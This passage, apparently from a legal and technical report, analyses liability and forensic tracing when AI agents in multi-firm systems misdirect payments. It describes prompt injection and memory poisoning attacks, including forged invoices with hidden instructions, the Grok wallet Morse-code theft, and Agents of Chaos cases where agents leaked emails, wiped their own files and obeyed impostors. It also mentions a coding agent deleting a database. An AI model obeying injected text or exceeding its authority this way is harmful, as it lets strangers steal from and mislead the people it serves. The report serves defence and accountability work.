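A developer debugging its own system usually has all of this evidence, but the French buyer would have very little of it, and each firm might have only its own half. For example, the Irish firm might see the Singapore agent's reply but not what that agent had looked up. The EU's new product liability rules let courts order disclosure of such evidence in consumer cases, and these results suggest that disclosure could change which company looks responsible.

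Even with a full trace, investigators must still work out how each agent used what it received. An agent can pass on another's mistake or introduce a new one by misreading a correct answer. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly listed Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer went through to the end. *CoLFA* (2026) also points out that an error can appear at a step without having started there.

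BLADE works through a trace in three stages:

1. It estimates which earlier steps each later step relied on.
2. At the most important of these handoffs, it checks whether the receiving agent used the information properly, passed on an existing error, introduced a new one or made a repair.
3. It gives these findings to a model along with the whole trace, and the model picks the decisive step. The model may overrule the findings.

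The second stage would suit the case in which the purchasing agent read too much into the reply "account valid". The reply was accurate, but the purchasing agent used it incorrectly.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failures. Tracing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results, while checking how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points to step accuracy on each of four test sets. On the 58 long Who&When traces, BLADE found the right step 31% of the time, against 24% when the same model just read the trace, a difference of four traces. *DeFA* (2026), which maps how errors spread through a run, reports larger gains of 7.6 to 9.8 points over earlier methods on Who&When. Both approaches help, but neither reliably finds the exact step on long traces.

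### Replaying the run

All these methods ask a model to judge a record. Counterfactual replay runs part of the task again to see whether the outcome changes, which gives more direct evidence of causation. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the procedure:

1. Restore exactly what the agent had in front of it before a particular step, including its instructions, tools and earlier messages.
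2. Let the same model make that decision again, or force it to act differently.
3. Let the agents continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare how often the bad outcome occurs.

In the payment case, an investigator could rerun the purchasing agent 100 times from the moment it received the reply "account valid". If the agent asked for more proof in 70 of those reruns, its decision to pay was fairly unusual and mattered to the result. If it paid every time, the cause probably lies earlier, perhaps in the reply or in the instructions the Irish firm had written.

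When an investigator reruns an early step, the agents also make all the later decisions again. A harmless early step can therefore look important, because rerunning it gives the agents another chance to avoid the real mistake later. Shah addresses this by choosing the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference to whether the failure occurs.

Replay has so far improved accuracy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let their tool rerun parts of a task, its accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure rose from 30% to 33%, and its accuracy in finding the agent hardly changed.

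### When either error would have been enough

Changing one step at a time fails to identify the cause when two errors overlap. Suppose the purchasing agent takes an account number from the wrong invoice and passes it to a payment agent run by another firm. The payment agent ignores that number and uses one from its own memory, for an account that no longer belongs to the supplier. Correcting either error alone would still send the payment to the wrong account.

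| Purchasing agent | Payment agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | €0 |
| Wrong | Correct | €100,000 |
| Correct | Wrong | €100,000 |
| Wrong | Wrong | €100,000 |

If an investigator corrects only the purchasing agent's error, the payment agent still uses the old account. If the investigator corrects only the payment agent's error, that agent pays into the wrong account it was given. Neither correction reduces the loss, so a tool that tests one error at a time gives both errors a score of zero.

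The Shapley value avoids this result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a total among several contributors. It adds the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds to the loss. If the purchasing agent's error comes first, it adds €100,000 and the payment agent's error adds nothing. In the other order, the payment agent's error adds €100,000 and the purchasing agent's adds nothing. The average is €50,000 each:

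Purchasing agent's share = ½ × (€100,000 − €0) + ½ × (€100,000 − €100,000) = €50,000

Ten errors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so tools usually sample the possible orders. Shah tested this sampling on an artificial system in which a failure required two errors together. It assigned the two errors 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility, close to the correct equal split, and almost none to an irrelevant third step.

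The Shapley value divides a loss equally between two errors when both were necessary to cause it. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example from a simulated payment system, in which one missing message and others arriving in the wrong order together cost a merchant $28. Repairing either fault would have prevented the whole loss, so each was assigned $14.

A lawyer would want to know which of these situations had occurred. In Sharma's example, each fault passes the usual test for factual causation, because the merchant would have lost nothing without it. In the example with two wrong accounts, neither error passes, and the buyer would need one of the exceptions that courts make for such cases. The equal shares don't show this difference, so an expert who presents them should also show the outcomes used to calculate them, as in the table above.

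### What replay assumes

An investigator who wants to rerun the failure needs the exact state of every agent involved and permission to run them. That is realistic inside one company but difficult when a rival's agent took part. The agents must also use the same models as before. If a developer has since changed or withdrawn one, the rerun shows what a different model would have done.

The investigator also cannot send real payments again, so simulated tools have to respond as the bank would have. Models can answer differently each time, and Shah notes that this can happen even at a service's most predictable setting. Replay therefore estimates how likely the loss would have been after a given change, but it cannot establish with certainty what would have happened.

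The most important assumption is that the true cause is among the things the investigator can change. Sharma simulated 545 payment losses with known causes, 365 of which were caused by faults such as lost or delayed messages. A tool that could change only the agent's actions wrongly attributed all 365 losses, totaling $114,383, to the agent. This was inevitable because the tool could not identify a message as the cause.

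Once Sharma allowed the tools to repair messages as well, two methods identified the cause in every case. One used Shapley values and needed about 280 reruns per loss. The other looked for the smallest set of faults that, when repaired together, removed the loss, and it needed between two and three reruns. The second method is the obvious choice for someone who only wants to know what to fix.

Sharma's agents were simple programs that always acted the same way, so the replays were exact and the scores are better than should be expected with language models. But the warning about missing causes applies to real incidents. In the PocketOS case, a tool that examined only the coding agent's steps would have identified the command that deleted the database as the cause, and could not have identified Railway's decision to carry out such commands without delay.

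### From a tool's answer to a court's finding

Opus 5's 82% score is how often the model agreed with expert labels on 28 failures in one research system. This payment came from different agents that belong to different companies, so the score is not the probability that the model is right about it. The score therefore doesn't show that the model's answer meets the usual standard in a civil case, where a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. A tool can also do well on a benchmark partly because the same agent usually fails, and a court should not hold a company responsible merely because agents like its own often make mistakes.

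A claim can still succeed when the tool's step score is 36%, because a court can combine the tool's answer with testimony, contracts, replays and the companies' own records. The tool may be most useful for picking out the ten steps an expert should read first. If someone deliberately interfered with the agents, investigators must also trace the attacker.

Sometimes the court won't need to identify a step or even an agent. The tribunal in the Air Canada case never found out why the chatbot was wrong. If the Irish firm were liable to the buyer for the Singapore firm's mistakes as well as its own, the buyer could win without proving which agent had erred. Which agent erred would matter later, when the two firms divided the cost.

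Causal shares also measure something different from legal fault. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates its method with two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. The method uses Shapley values to give the first car a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both had braked.

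The first car gets the larger share because braking would have done more good in its case. A court might well assign the larger share to the second car. If that car slid so easily because its owner had neglected the tyres, the owner may have been more careless than the first car's. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and their shares should not be read as percentages of legal fault either.

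The same applies to the two agents that each used a wrong account. A Shapley calculation assigns each agent half of the loss. But suppose the purchasing agent's developer had tested it thoroughly and required a second check on every invoice, while the payment agent's developer had ignored repeated complaints about outdated accounts. A court could then put all the fault on the payment agent's developer. It could also put some on the buyer for failing to telephone the supplier, an omission that would not appear in any trace.

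## Who is responsible when an attacker manipulates an agent?

Suppose the French buyer lost the €100,000 to a thief who emailed the purchasing agent a forged invoice with a new account number and a hidden instruction to treat the account as already approved. The agent paid. The thief is clearly to blame but has probably disappeared with the money, so the buyer will try to recover the loss from the companies whose systems let the theft happen. Each company can now respond that a criminal caused the loss.

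### How outsiders get an agent to obey them

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, to make the agent do what the attacker wants. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A database can keep commands separate from data, so programmers can prevent that attack completely. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C concluded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

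This is different from an ordinary lie. If the invoice had only given a false account number, the agent would have been like a clerk who believes a forgery. But a clerk who read "skip the usual checks" in a supplier's email would normally realise that a supplier can't waive them.

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information or instructions in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. The harm may come weeks later, during a task that contains nothing hostile, and whoever set that task may have had no reason to suspect an attack.

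In both attacks the agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into misusing them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the file containing a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records without anyone breaking into the system. The purchasing agent's payment would look equally proper in a bank's records, because the agent had the power to pay. It therefore matters who gave the agent its powers and why they were so broad.

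### *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. The team built the agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, email and other tools. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine and an account on a chat server where people other than its owner could message it. The agents could run almost any command on their machines and edit their own operating instructions.

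The agents did most of what strangers asked if it wasn't obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email.

Impersonation worked too. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the change in the channel where they had already been talking, but not in a new private channel, where it deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative access. In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email all its contacts a false accusation about a named person.

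The memory poisoning attack was slower. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a route to that agent as well.

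Some attacks failed because the agents refused to pass encoded instructions to other agents, forge an email's sender or alter stored emails. Two agents also rejected a stranger who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking the account that the stranger said was stolen, and then took each other's agreement as confirmation.

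Shapira and colleagues discuss an incident in which someone other than its owner asked the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup after that person had twice approved this. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the secret was still on the email provider's server. The researchers ask whether the fault lay with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model, but they don't choose among them. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and that builders and deployers should at least state what human oversight exists and what it can achieve.

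The experiment is good evidence that such attacks can work, but it did not measure how often they do, and few businesses would give an agent such broad powers. The conclusion about responsibility also seems too pessimistic legally. A court could tell from the chat logs who asked for the deletion, and it is clear who gave Ash the ability to carry it out. A court can find more than one person at fault. Assigning responsibility is harder when the person who asked is an anonymous thief.

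### Thefts from agents that hold money

The best-documented loss so far involved two agents. Bankr runs a bot that makes cryptocurrency transfers when people request them in posts on X, and it had automatically created a wallet for Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker expanded the wallet's permissions in May 2026 and posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded the message in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order to send the attacker tokens worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer later said 80% of the funds had come back.

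BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as explaining that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr held no keys. This explains whose wallet it was, but Bankr had also decided which posts its bot would treat as orders, and that decision let a stranger spend the money.

An agent can also lose money to a stranger who doesn't trick it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent that someone asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent, apparently by mistake, sent its entire holding of another token, which its operator estimated was worth about $450,000. A cap on payments would have limited both losses, so a claimant who can point to a missing cap may not need to establish whether there was an attack.

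Criminals are now trying to manipulate agents with forged invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000 that contained hidden instructions for email agents. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and also used familiar tactics to pressure human readers, including a discount that was about to expire. Another firm, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

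No widely reported ruling or settlement has yet decided who pays when an outsider manipulates an agent, but a US judge has punished a litigant for trying. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes how he hid instructions in a court filing telling any AI system that read it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his electronic filing privileges.

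### Does the thief's crime excuse everyone else?

A negligence claim by the buyer against the Irish firm would go roughly like this:

1. The thief committed fraud and owes the buyer €100,000.
2. The buyer cannot find the thief, so it sues the Irish firm for failing to take reasonable care.
3. The firm replies that the thief's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between any carelessness and the loss.
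4. The buyer answers that the firm should have foreseen this kind of crime and guarded against it.
5. The buyer then has to prove that a reasonable safeguard was missing and would have stopped the theft.

An attacker who steals through prompt injection is almost certainly liable, although hacking law may be the wrong basis. *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that a claim under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires direct access to the victim's system, and someone who injects a prompt never accesses it directly. Fraud law fits better, and the UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements made to a machine, even if no person reads them.

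The attacker's crime does not necessarily excuse the firm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against. Under the US *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, too, a crime does not excuse someone if the likelihood of that crime is what made their conduct careless.

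Much therefore depends on foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that US courts may consider it at three stages of a negligence claim. They may ask whether harm was foreseeable enough to create a duty of care, whether a reasonable person would have taken more precautions against it, and whether the injury was close enough to the risk the defendant created. Claimants describe the risk in general terms ("someone might trick the agent into paying them"), while defendants describe the particular chain of events. Most state courts accept a general description when they assess precautions, but they look more closely at the details when they assess whether the injury was close enough to the risk. A claim can fail at that last stage because the harm came about in an unexpected way.

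Abungu wants courts to recognise broad categories of foreseeable harm when they decide whether a duty exists, because developers chose to build systems that are hard to predict. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the buyer. English courts are also reluctant to impose a duty of care for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for them. The buyer's contract with the Irish firm largely solves this problem, since a firm that sells a payment service must normally use reasonable care in providing it.

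### A known weakness, a lost safeguard and a new attack

Prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody has solved. The buyer's better complaint is therefore that the Irish firm let an email change where €100,000 went, knowing that models can obey instructions planted in what they read. If the buyer complained instead that the model obeyed the invoice, the firm would have a good answer, because it isn't careless to fail at something no one can do.

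David C's advice supports the second complaint. Developers should assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool it has, and should limit those tools with ordinary code that the model cannot override. One simple rule is to reduce an agent's powers to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A supplier cannot approve its own new bank account, so an agent processing the supplier's email should not be able to approve it either. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C suggests that the task may be unsuitable for a language model. A court could therefore find that it was careless to let the agent pay new accounts at all.

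US courts sometimes weigh a precaution with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose one in every 1,000 emails announcing a supplier's new bank account is forged, and the payment at stake is €100,000. The expected loss is €100 per email. Calling the supplier on a number already on file might cost €5 in staff time, so a firm that skips the call looks careless even if it has an excellent model.

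Recent tests suggest that firms should not rely on the model alone. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports 20 trials in which two Claude models managed a cryptocurrency wallet. Both models ignored a forged invoice but tried to deposit money with a fake service they found in documentation. A list of approved recipients, which the models could not change, blocked the deposits. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, and nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Those traps were mostly repeat charges and inflated prices, which a spending rule could also catch.

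*APort Vault* (2026) provides evidence that stronger safeguards were available. In a public contest, people tried to talk a payment agent into sending money to recipients outside its policy. The strictest level carried a $5,000 prize and drew 853 recorded attacks, none of which extracted a forbidden payment during the live event. But such a safeguard would not protect the buyer if the thief got a new account onto the approved list before the agent paid, so the telephone call still matters.

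Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Negligence does not cover every loss. If the Irish firm had called the supplier, capped the payment and still lost the money, it would not have been negligent, and the buyer would need a contract that promised a refund.

A firm that knew about a specific danger and dropped its protection is in a much worse legal position. According to CryptoSlate, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another, but the rewritten agent lacked this block. Bankr could hardly call the attack unforeseeable after building a defence against it, and keeping that defence would have taken very little effort. Anna Collard, an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents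 go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that "misconfiguration", which can sound like bad luck, may be evidence of a breach of duty, especially if an agent had powers it did not need.

A defendant has the best chance of avoiding liability when the attack is new, but most attacks are new only in their wording. David C notes that attackers can rephrase an injection in endless ways, so a firm that blocks only known phrases should expect to miss some attacks. An encoded message and a forged invoice both use a stranger's text to move money, and I expect most courts to treat them as the same kind of risk.

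The answer would be different if the thief had exploited an unknown flaw in the bank's software to change the account number after the Irish firm had checked it by phone. No reasonable precaution by the firm would have prevented that loss.

The EU's new product liability rules are stricter where they apply. The producer of a defective product cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party, even an attacker who exploited a cybersecurity vulnerability. If an attacker hijacked a family's home assistant and wiped their photos, the assistant's developer could not reduce the compensation by the attacker's share of the blame. The family would still have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Producers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that is hard to argue about prompt injection,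 which was named in 2022. The French buyer still could not use these rules because it is a business.

### Who should bear the loss from the forged invoice?

| Party | The case against it | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Never telephoned the supplier about the new account | It was paying for a service to handle this |
| Irish firm (deployer) | Let an email change where the money went | It had a specialist check the account |
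| Singapore firm (sub-agent developer) | Approved the thief's account | It confirmed only that the account existed |
| US model developer | Its model followed a stranger's instructions | It did not decide what the agent could pay |
| Bank | Sent the money | The buyer's own agent ordered the payment |

The Irish firm has the weakest position, because it controlled the agent's powers and could easily have added a check. Its reliance on the Singapore firm helps its case only if the second check was independent. The check was not independent if the checking agent relied on the forged invoice that the purchasing agent had forwarded from the thief. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case, in which two agents confirmed each other's mistake.

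The Singapore firm's liability depends on what it promised. If it advertised a service that confirms who owns an account, and a few hidden words in an invoice defeated that service, the Irish firm has a good claim for breach of contract. The buyer has no contract with the Singapore firm, so would have to show that the firm took on responsibility towards the agent's users.

The US company could have trained its model to resist prompt injection better, but it could not have made the model immune, and it did not control payments. A claim against it would be stronger if it had told customers that its model was safe from prompt injection. David C warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop these attacks.

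The buyer's share of the fault depends on what it should have known. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users will become easier to hold negligent as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. Hyperdimensional asked in 2025 whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the cost of a prompt injection they could not have foreseen. Few buyers of machine parts have heard of prompt injection, but most finance departments know that thieves send fake notices of changed bank details. A court could reasonably assign a small share of the fault to a buyer who saw the new account and did nothing, and none to a buyer who never saw it.

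### When must the bank refund the money?

Under EU payment law, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A clerk who believes a forged invoice and approves the transfer has authorised it, so the business usually bears the loss. A court would probably treat the purchasing agent's payment the same way, because the agent paid with access that the buyer had given it.

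The buyer could argue that it had consented to pay its suppliers, not to make payments that a thief dictated. That argument would be stronger if the bank had agreed to let the agent pay only certain accounts. If the thief had stolen the buyer's login details and made the transfer directly, the payment would have been unauthorised and the bank would normally have to refund it.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before a euro transfer, and warn the payer if it does not. A bank that fails to offer this check must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result. The bank is generally not liable if it warns the customer and the customer pays anyway. When an agent makes the payment, the warning may reach only the agent. The Irish firm should therefore make its agent stop at any mismatch, and failing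 to do so would be strong evidence of carelessness.

British law starts from a similar position. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. But since October 2024, regulators have required banks to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses for this kind of fraud on payments within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

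A very small British firm that lost money through its agent might therefore recover most of it, while the French buyer would not qualify. The British firm's claim could still be disputed, because the rules describe a fraudster who deceives the customer, and here the thief deceived only the customer's software. That would be a poor reason to refuse a refund, since the customer is still a victim of the same crime and has lost the same amount. Regulators should settle the point before agents make many more payments.

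## How far back can an attack involving agents be traced?

The buyer can sue the Irish firm without learning who forged the invoice, but it has to show how the forgery led to the payment. To recover money from the thief, the buyer has to know who the thief is. An investigator works backwards from the payment, and each step requires different evidence.

| Step | What the investigator needs | Where the trail often ends |
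|---|---|---|
| From the payment to the text that caused it | Everything the agent read before paying, and its tool calls | A log of what the agent wrote but not what it read |
| From that text to its entry point | Source code, and records of where stored information came from | A memory entry with no date or source |
| From the entry point to the attacker | Records from email, hosting, AI and payment companies | An account in a false name |

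### Which text made the agent act?

An agent may read thousands of words before it pays an invoice. In *AttnTrace* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues look for the influential ones using attention weights, the numbers a language model computes to set how much each earlier word affects the next one. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the material into passages, for example of 100 words each.
2. Run the material and the resulting output through a model, and record the attention weights between them.
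3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest weights, because most of the others are noise.
4. Repeat this 30 times with a random 40% of the passages, and average the scores.

The last step helps when an attacker has planted several passages with the same aim, because the passages split the attention and each one looks less important than it was.

In one test of AttnTrace, researchers planted five false passages among the 50 that a model retrieved. On average, 95% of the five passages AttnTrace picked were planted, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. AttnTrace also worked on a healthcare agent with a poisoned memory, and on an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to praise the paper. GPT-4o-mini had recommended accepting the paper, and AttnTrace ranked the passage with the instruction first.

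Outsiders can't read the attention weights of a closed model, so Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a stand-in. For outputs from GPT-5, AttnTrace still found 92% of the planted passages. A defendant's expert could object that Llama's attention shows little about what influenced GPT-5. Better evidence comes from removing the passages AttnTrace had picked, which cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

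AttnTrace always picks the highest-scoring passages, so its answer does not establish that anyone attacked the agent. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for an attack by comparing each tool call with what the user's request allowed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to copy a software release into a repository. Text on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key and later wipe its working memory. These two actions share no data, so a tool that follows data from step to step can't connect them. AgentTracer connects them through the agent's written reasoning and follows the unauthorised steps back to where they began. If they began with outside content, it reports an injection and the line of the log where that content arrived. Otherwise, it leaves open the possibility that the agent misunderstood its task.

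The Irish firm would care about that distinction, because it can't blame a criminal for its agent's own mistake. In tests on 600 successful attacks hidden among 9,000 ordinary tool calls, AgentTracer found the exact line in 94% of cases. But it needs a log that the attacker could not alter, and it depends on written reasoning that may not match what drove the model's choice.

### How did that text get in?

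An investigator who finds the malicious text still has to work out how it reached the agent. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) define the compromise entry point as the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application. They identify that call by its name, file and line of code.

Their motivating case involves GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that had produced a report with false information. An analyst suspected that the model had made the information up, that web pages had been manipulated or that the knowledge base had been poisoned, and used the log to rule out the first two. But the source code contained 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content. The log helped the analyst exclude only 377 of them, leaving 1,518 that would have taken hours to check by hand. It recorded activities such as planning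 an outline, but not which lines of code carried them out.

Cai and colleagues built a tool called ORIGIN to close this gap. It analyzes the source code to find where data from each call can flow, and groups the program's functions by the kind of information they handle, such as web pages or stored memory. Developers must first label a small share of the functions (2% to 9% in the tests). The analyst can then ask a general question, such as whether anything from the knowledge base can reach the model's prompt, and then a narrower one about particular variables. Across eight incidents in five applications, an analyst using ORIGIN found every entry point, using two queries each for five incidents and four each for the other three.

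Tracing an attack with two phases took twice as many queries. In one incident, an application saved an attacker's chat message and later retrieved it during another user's conversation. The analyst traced each phase separately and connected them through the database table they shared. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule. The agent stored it as a user preference and wiped its own workspace in a later session. An investigator with only the log of that second session would see an agent apparently following its user's wishes.

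ORIGIN covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. If the code always searches the web, then builds a prompt, then writes a report, an analyst can read the code to find the routes an attack could take. When the model chooses each next step, almost any tool's output can lead to almost any action, and an analyst can find the route taken only in the record of that run. Cai and colleagues therefore exclude agents such as OpenClaw, except where both the entry point and the harmful action lie outside the part that the model controls.

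This limit is serious for the cases considered so far. The purchasing agent chooses its own checking service, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database searched for a token nobody had given it, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw. ORIGIN's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would work on the agents most likely to cause unexpected, expensive damage. AgentTracer does handle agents that choose their own steps. It finds a line in a log, which would usually be enough for a court, but not the line of code to repair.

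The entry point can also change who should pay. If the thief's account number arrived by email, the buyer can ask why the Irish firm let an email redirect a payment. If it came from a supplier list that only the buyer's staff could edit, the buyer has to explain how it got there.

### Who put it there?

An entry point rarely identifies a person. The forged invoice leads to an email address, and the payment leads to a bank account that the thief may have paid someone else to open. Investigators then need records from several companies, often through courts or police in several countries. If the attacker worked for a government, whether the attack counts as that state's act is a further legal question.

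An attacker who uses an AI agent adds another gap to the trail. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose it was, while the company hosting the agent's model knows the account but not what the agent did outside the company's systems. In 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed their actions, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected.

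Chocron and colleagues propose closing this gap by having an authorised investigator put a distinctive signal, such as an invented reference code, into something the agent will read. The investigator then asks model vendors to search their logs for the signal around that time. The vendors recovered every code in the researchers' simulated conversations. An operator who wants to hide can remove such a code by rewriting all incoming text before the model sees it, so the researchers also tested combinations of subtler properties, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic.

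These subtler signals can match innocent users. At one setting, the method found 96% of the marked conversations but also flagged 1.5% of the unmarked ones. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, about 150 unrelated conversations would match along with the one being traced. A stricter setting would cut that to about 20, but would find only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the matches as candidates for someone to review.

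Detection in conversations fell from 96% to 19% at the first setting when an attacker knew which properties the investigators might use and rewrote them. The method also doesn't work on an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which someone may have stolen.

### Can investigators link separate attacks to one source?

An attacker who hits many targets leaves clues at each one, and combining them might reveal more than the clues from any single attack. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026), Park, Choi and colleagues tested whether software can tell which attacks belong to the same campaign. They generated 2,000 artificial sessions with AI agents, of which 70% were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to campaigns by 24 invented attackers. Their method compares sessions by the order in which agents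 used their tools and by the writing style of the prompts, and they found that adding timing did not improve it.

The method scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This means that 82% of the time, it rates two attacks from the same campaign as more similar than two from different campaigns. The researchers also asked language models to sort the sessions, and the best of them scored 0.51.

Much of that success came from writing style. The score fell to 0.60 in a harder test that compared attacks by one attacker in two styles with attacks by different attackers in the same style. Style alone scored 0.27, well below chance, because it linked attacks by different attackers. A criminal could therefore implicate someone else by copying their style.

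False matches are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use this method in court. The 2,000 sessions form about two million possible pairs, of which only 1,728 are true matches. Of the 20 pairs the method ranked most similar, 2 were correct. A method can do well at comparing two pairs and still give mostly wrong answers when true matches are this rare. Park and colleagues recommend filtering out harmless sessions first and using the ranking only to choose what an analyst should examine.

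Incomplete records weaken the method gradually. When the researchers deleted half of the tool calls, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.76. Removing the prompts lowered the score more, from 0.70 to 0.58, in a small test on real agent software. A correct link shows only that two attacks had the same source, so investigators still have to trace one of them to a person.

### Right answers without evidence

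Investigators increasingly use language models to read logs and write up what happened. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 saved runs of agents that handled simulated bank accounts to examine whether the evidence supports such write-ups.

In one run, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account on it. It cited "in-3", a label for one of its inputs, as its basis for the payment. A separate table recorded that "in-3" meant the bill. Without that table, a reader can see that the account number appeared in the bill but can't establish that the agent cited the bill, so the correct finding is that the evidence is insufficient.

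The researchers withheld the table and asked two models which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, answering required the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered in 26 of them and was correct in 22, while GPT-5.6 Luna answered in 21 and was correct in 12. An evaluation that checked only for correct answers would have rated Sonnet highly, even though its answers were guesses.

With the table restored, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Both still made some unsupported claims. A simple program that looked up the labels handled all 64 cases correctly with or without the table, because it gave no answer when the link was missing. An investigator should use the program for questions like this.

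Getting 22 of 26 answers right in one simulated bank is weak evidence about this payment, though a party might argue that it is good enough for a civil case. The benchmark scores for finding the agent at fault have the same limitation. The guesses also look just like supported findings, so the other side can't tell which ones to challenge. US federal courts require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and an expert who can't point to the record behind a finding will struggle to meet that standard.

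Courts accept inferences. If an agent read a bill and immediately paid the account on it, a judge could reasonably conclude that the agent had relied on the bill. The expert should present this as an inference and set out the facts behind it, so that the other side can offer a different explanation. Asking a second model for confirmation adds little, since Sonnet and Luna made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases. The table can prove what the agent cited, but not why it paid.

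### Missing, altered and misleading records

Most agent logs exist to help developers fix bugs. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that such logs can't prove who wrote an entry, where it belongs in the sequence or whether the record is complete. Companies can sign and seal their records in advance so that later changes are detectable, but an investigator has to work with whatever records exist after the attack.

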